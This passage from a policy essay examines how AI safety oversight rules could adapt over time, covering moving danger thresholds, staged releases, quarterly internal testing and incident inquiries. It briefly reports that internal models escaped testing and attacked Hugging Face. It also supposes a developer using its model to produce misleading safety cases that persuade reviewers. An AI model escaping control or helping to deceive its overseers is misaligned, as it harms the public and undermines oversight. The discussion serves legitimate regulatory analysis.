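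The strongest reply is Pierce's (2014) *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, which objects that the Interior study measures time from the proposal, when the agency has already done most of the work. Studies that include drafting find that rules take six to eight years in total. Pierce also argues that most of the rules in the sample were minor, and that nobody had claimed minor rules were slow. He says every study of rules with large economic effects has found that they take many years.

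The Interior data give him some support. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished virtually all its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60% of its rules on endangered species, which involve difficult science and angry landowners. A rule that set the danger threshold for AI models would also rest on disputed science, and a lot of money would depend on it. Even a year would be too slow, because developers might replace the models that prompted the rule before it took effect.

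The administration has avoided this problem by not making a formal rule. Its framework is voluntary and secret, and officials can change it overnight. But McGarity warned about this kind of detour. If officials raised the threshold, outsiders couldn't tell whether a test result or a call from a chief executive had prompted the change.

A law could separate the rules that should change often from those that shouldn't. Winter and Bullock want definitions that officials can update faster than Congress can amend a statute. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission change its computing threshold without new legislation. The developer's right to reasons and an appeal should stay in the statute, where officials can't revise it.

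### Agencies that planned to change their minds

Some regulators plan in advance to revisit their own rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that committed in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch and gathered new evidence to do so. They assembled 32 reported attempts to revise old rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They excluded more than half because they couldn't confirm that anyone had carried them out or because the changes were minor. Others revised rules without new evidence, or gathered evidence and left the rules alone. The highway safety agency, for example, published studies of its old rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had changed a rule because of one.

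Five of the 32 cases passed. They were programmes on air pollution, aircraft safety, drugs already on the market, human nutrition and animal feed. These figures don't give a success rate, because the researchers found their cases by asking around and expected to have missed some. But presidents from Carter to Clinton had ordered agencies to review their old rules, and only the first President Bush's effort left a public account of what the agencies did.

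The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review each of its main air standards every five years. Agency scientists summarise the new research, outside experts check the summary, and other officials then decide whether to change the standard. Congress also paid for ten years of research on airborne particles, timed to inform the reviews. The particle standard first covered all airborne particles, then only those under 10 micrometres, and later added limits for those under 2.5, as evidence grew that the smallest do the most harm.

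The agency often missed the five-year deadline, and several reviews began only after somebody sued. Reviews could also be delayed or never happen under Executive Order 14409, which gives nobody a right to sue if the agencies fail to revisit their benchmark.

In the five programmes surveyed, Congress or another outsider usually imposed the duty to reconsider rules, because agencies have reasons to avoid it. A change of mind looks weak, companies dislike obeying a rule that may soon disappear, and budgets are tight. All five programmes also separated the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. American AI policy has a version of that separation, since CAISI tests models and the NSA designates them, but no outside body requires agencies to reconsider the rules. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report, shows that researchers were already considering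 adaptive regulation for driverless cars and synthetic biology.

Drug regulators have tried something closer to a controlled release. In 2012 Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency and colleagues proposed adaptive licensing, in which a regulator first approves a drug for a small group of patients who need it badly, collects evidence on how they do, and then widens or narrows the licence. The agency began a pilot in 2014. Critics feared that companies would be slow to produce the later evidence and that regulators would struggle to withdraw a drug once patients relied on it.

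In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave early approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker ran another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023 because the company contested the withdrawal. Congress now lets the FDA require that the follow-up trial be under way before granting early approval. A government that gives an AI model to 50 trusted partners should likewise decide beforehand which results would make it narrow their access, and who would have to act.

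### A threshold that moves by itself

Ball proposed a moving threshold for hacking tests that never falls below the best open-weight model's score, so no committee has to revise it. He offered it as a stopgap for a few months and expected the range of risks to grow beyond what it could cover.

Officials can still set the threshold higher than that floor. If *D* is the score they consider dangerous and *O* is the best open-weight score so far, then the threshold *T* is

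*T* = max(*D*, *O*)

The moving part has no effect until *O* reaches *D*, which happens only when somebody has published an open-weight model that officials already consider dangerous. That is when it matters most that an automatic rule works well.

The following three releases are invented. Each model gets a single combined score from tests with and without safeguards. Officials consider a score of 60 dangerous, and the best open-weight model starts at 50.

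| Release | Score | Threshold that day | Result | Threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: closed model, US developer | 70 | 60 | Staged release | 60 |
| May: open-weight model, foreign developer | 72 | 60 | Published without review | 72 |
| June: closed model, another US developer | 71 | 72 | Normal release | 72 |

In January the rule does what Ball wants. Trusted partners get the model first and have about four months to repair their software. In May the open-weight model ends that advantage, and the threshold jumps by 12 points.

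In June a closed model well above the danger level goes on sale to everyone. Attackers can already download a slightly better open-weight model, but running it takes expensive chips and some skill, whereas anyone with a credit card can use the closed one. Unless its safeguards hold, the June release could give many more people the same ability.

The bigger failure comes in May. The most dangerous event of the year has just happened, and the rule only requires relaxing the standard for everybody else. Hospitals get no warning and agencies send no engineers, because in Ball's scheme that help follows from a staged release, and files that are already public can't be released in stages.

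The rule could require help for defenders whenever a model from any source exceeds the danger level, and use the comparison with open-weight models only to determine whether delaying a new release is worthwhile. In the example, CISA would start work in May, and the June model could still go on sale.

Errors in the tests would also push the threshold up permanently. If ten open-weight models all have a true score of 60 and the tests have a typical error of four points either way, the highest score will be about 66 on average. The rule would make that score the new minimum, with no step for lowering it when testers find the mistake. Retesting the leading open-weight model before raising the threshold would fix most of this problem.

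### Three shifts already under way

Officials designed the June order for closed models that are good at hacking and about to go on sale, but each part of that description is already going out of date.

As Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn, defences against biological weapons take far longer to build than software patches, so defenders would have to start well before a dangerous model existed.

In an invented example, models gain one point a month on a biology test and become dangerous at 80. If the defence is a software patch that takes three months, officials can wait until models reach 77. If it is a stockpile that takes two years, they have to order it at 56, when the best model still looks harmless. A 30-day review would give them one extra point of warning.

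An agency that assessed biological risks the way it assesses hacking risks would therefore keep clearing models until it was too late to prepare. It would need a lower threshold that triggered purchases without delaying any release. Officials would sometimes buy equipment for a threat that never came, but masks and disease surveillance also help against natural outbreaks. So far the administration has asked its science advisers to study the subject, which is a first step but a slow one given those lead times.

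The framework leaves out open-weight models, so the government has no agreed way to handle a dangerous one. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that in a crisis the security agencies would persuade political leaders that their only choice was to clamp down, perhaps by banning American open-weight models or barring foreign ones from American servers. A ban would have little effect on copies already abroad.

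CAISI has adapted better than the framework. It has tested Chinese open-weight models after their release because it could not get them earlier. But the pause in its public reports keeps its warnings from the businesses that need them. Lifting the pause for models that anyone can download would reveal few secrets and require no new skill.

According to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing, so a check just before public release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

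In June, Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, proposed a different approach, assessing the most capable models inside each company "regularly (say, quarterly)" whether or not a launch was near. She told Axios, in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, that companies have such strong reasons to launch fast that any test before a release is likely to be rushed. Drug approvals that bunched up before their deadlines suggest that she is right about the pressure.

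A fixed schedule would also let testers plan. The five developers with CAISI agreements would need 20 assessments a year. At three weeks each, that is 60 weeks of work, more than CAISI's one team could do, but two teams could handle it comfortably. The teams wouldn't face a queue when three companies launched in the same month.

With quarterly assessments, though, a company that can finish a model at any point in the quarter will use it for six weeks on average, and sometimes for three months, before anyone from outside tests it. Developers could avoid much of this delay by notifying the government when their own tests show a large jump in capabilities. The government would also lose some bargaining power, because a company waiting to launch has a reason to fix problems quickly, while one that gets a bad quarterly report can keep using the model and promise to investigate. Quarterly assessments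 would need some authority behind them, such as the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend internal use in an emergency.

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center wants safeguards to cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". Any such rule should make clear whether it applies to government offices, including the NSA, which would otherwise judge its own use of models like Mythos.

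### Better paperwork or better decisions

Each of these changes would take more staff, computing power and analysis, and AI could supply some of it. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) doubts that this would help much. Broughel is responding to an essay by Nick Caputo of Johns Hopkins University, who thinks AI could improve how agencies gather information, reason, decide and remember. Broughel replies that officials often make decisions outside the formal process and then use that process to justify them. Unless officials' incentives change, Broughel argues, AI will make their justifications look better but leave their decisions the same.

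He uses public comments as his example. A survey of 52 federal offices found that nearly all had made substantive changes to rules because of comments. Writing a good comment used to take expertise and money, so a detailed one suggested that its author knew the subject and had something at stake. With AI, people can write polished comments with almost no expertise or money. Even before that, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake. If officials can no longer tell informed comments from invented ones, they may discount them all, and then knowledgeable people will stop writing them.

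Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, found 84 cases across 11 jurisdictions in which AI may have caused a surge in submissions to government. Some German social courts, for instance, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Not all the surges began around the launch of ChatGPT, so AI may not explain every one. The researchers think governments can probably stop most floods, but the quickest remedies, such as fees, make services harder for people who need them to reach.

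Reviewers of frontier models are unlikely to be flooded with submissions, because only a few known companies submit anything. A bigger problem is that a developer could ask its own model to write a polished 400-page safety case overnight, with a plausible answer to every likely question. Testers can protect themselves by giving weight only to claims they can check by running the model.

The incentives of the officials who decide are harder to fix. Commerce could have used a good AI system to add ten persuasive pages of justification to the June letter that shut down Fable 5, but Anthropic would still have lost its model.

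In a reply printed with the article, Caputo argues that Congress, the courts and the public could use AI too. If they can check an agency's reasoning line by line, its officials have a stronger incentive to reason honestly. He concedes that a more capable government may not become more accountable and that legal reform is probably necessary.

His remedy works only if the people doing the checking can see the evidence. A congressional committee can't compare a designation with test results it doesn't have, however good its software is. Under the present secrecy, Broughel's argument about model releases is stronger. That could change if the committees got the files and if officials wrote down before each test what decision each result would lead to. An official who then decided differently would at least have to explain why.

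### Features that make revision likely

Expiry dates work best when both sides would lose something if the law lapsed. The act that lets the FDA charge drug companies for reviews expires every five years. Neither the agency nor the industry wants to lose the money, so they renegotiate the act each time. Review targets have moved in both directions as a result. The 1997 renewal shortened the target for standard drugs from 12 months to ten, and the 2012 renewal in effect gave reviewers two more months for novel drugs.

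But Congress can let a useful law lapse by accident. A 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, despite support in both parties. Congress did not revive it until November. An AI review law could avoid this by letting its testing rules expire while keeping the protection for companies' secrets in force.

Scheduled reviews need a date, a budget for new evidence and someone who can object if the review is late. Reviews of the air standards had all three and were still late. For hacking tests, five years between reviews would be far too long, and six months might be about right. Reviewers could check whether the leading models now solve nearly every task, whether open-weight models have passed the danger level, and whether any new kind of risk needs its own test.

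**Incident inquiries** let an agency learn between reviews. Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, independent of the Transportation Department in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. The regulator's staff still help with investigations but do not help decide the cause. The board also studies near misses. According to McCray and colleagues, it had made well over 10,000 recommendations by 2010, and the authorities had adopted more than 80% of them.

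An AI version could have investigated both the Hugging Face attack and UK AISI's test accident in July. It would need the right to see logs from both companies and government testers, since either may have caused the problem. It would also keep a written record, so less knowledge would be lost when testers leave.

**Published error rates** would show whether an agency was learning. A second team could retest some models the first team had cleared or restricted, without knowing the earlier decisions. The agency could then publish how often the two teams disagreed and how often the first team turned out to be wrong, without naming any model or revealing the test tasks.

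Estimating the error rate reliably would take time. If the second team rechecked 20 decisions in a year and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. After 100 checks without a mistake, that limit would fall to about 3%. Britain and the United States could reach 100 checks sooner by pooling their results, provided their testers were looking for the same things.
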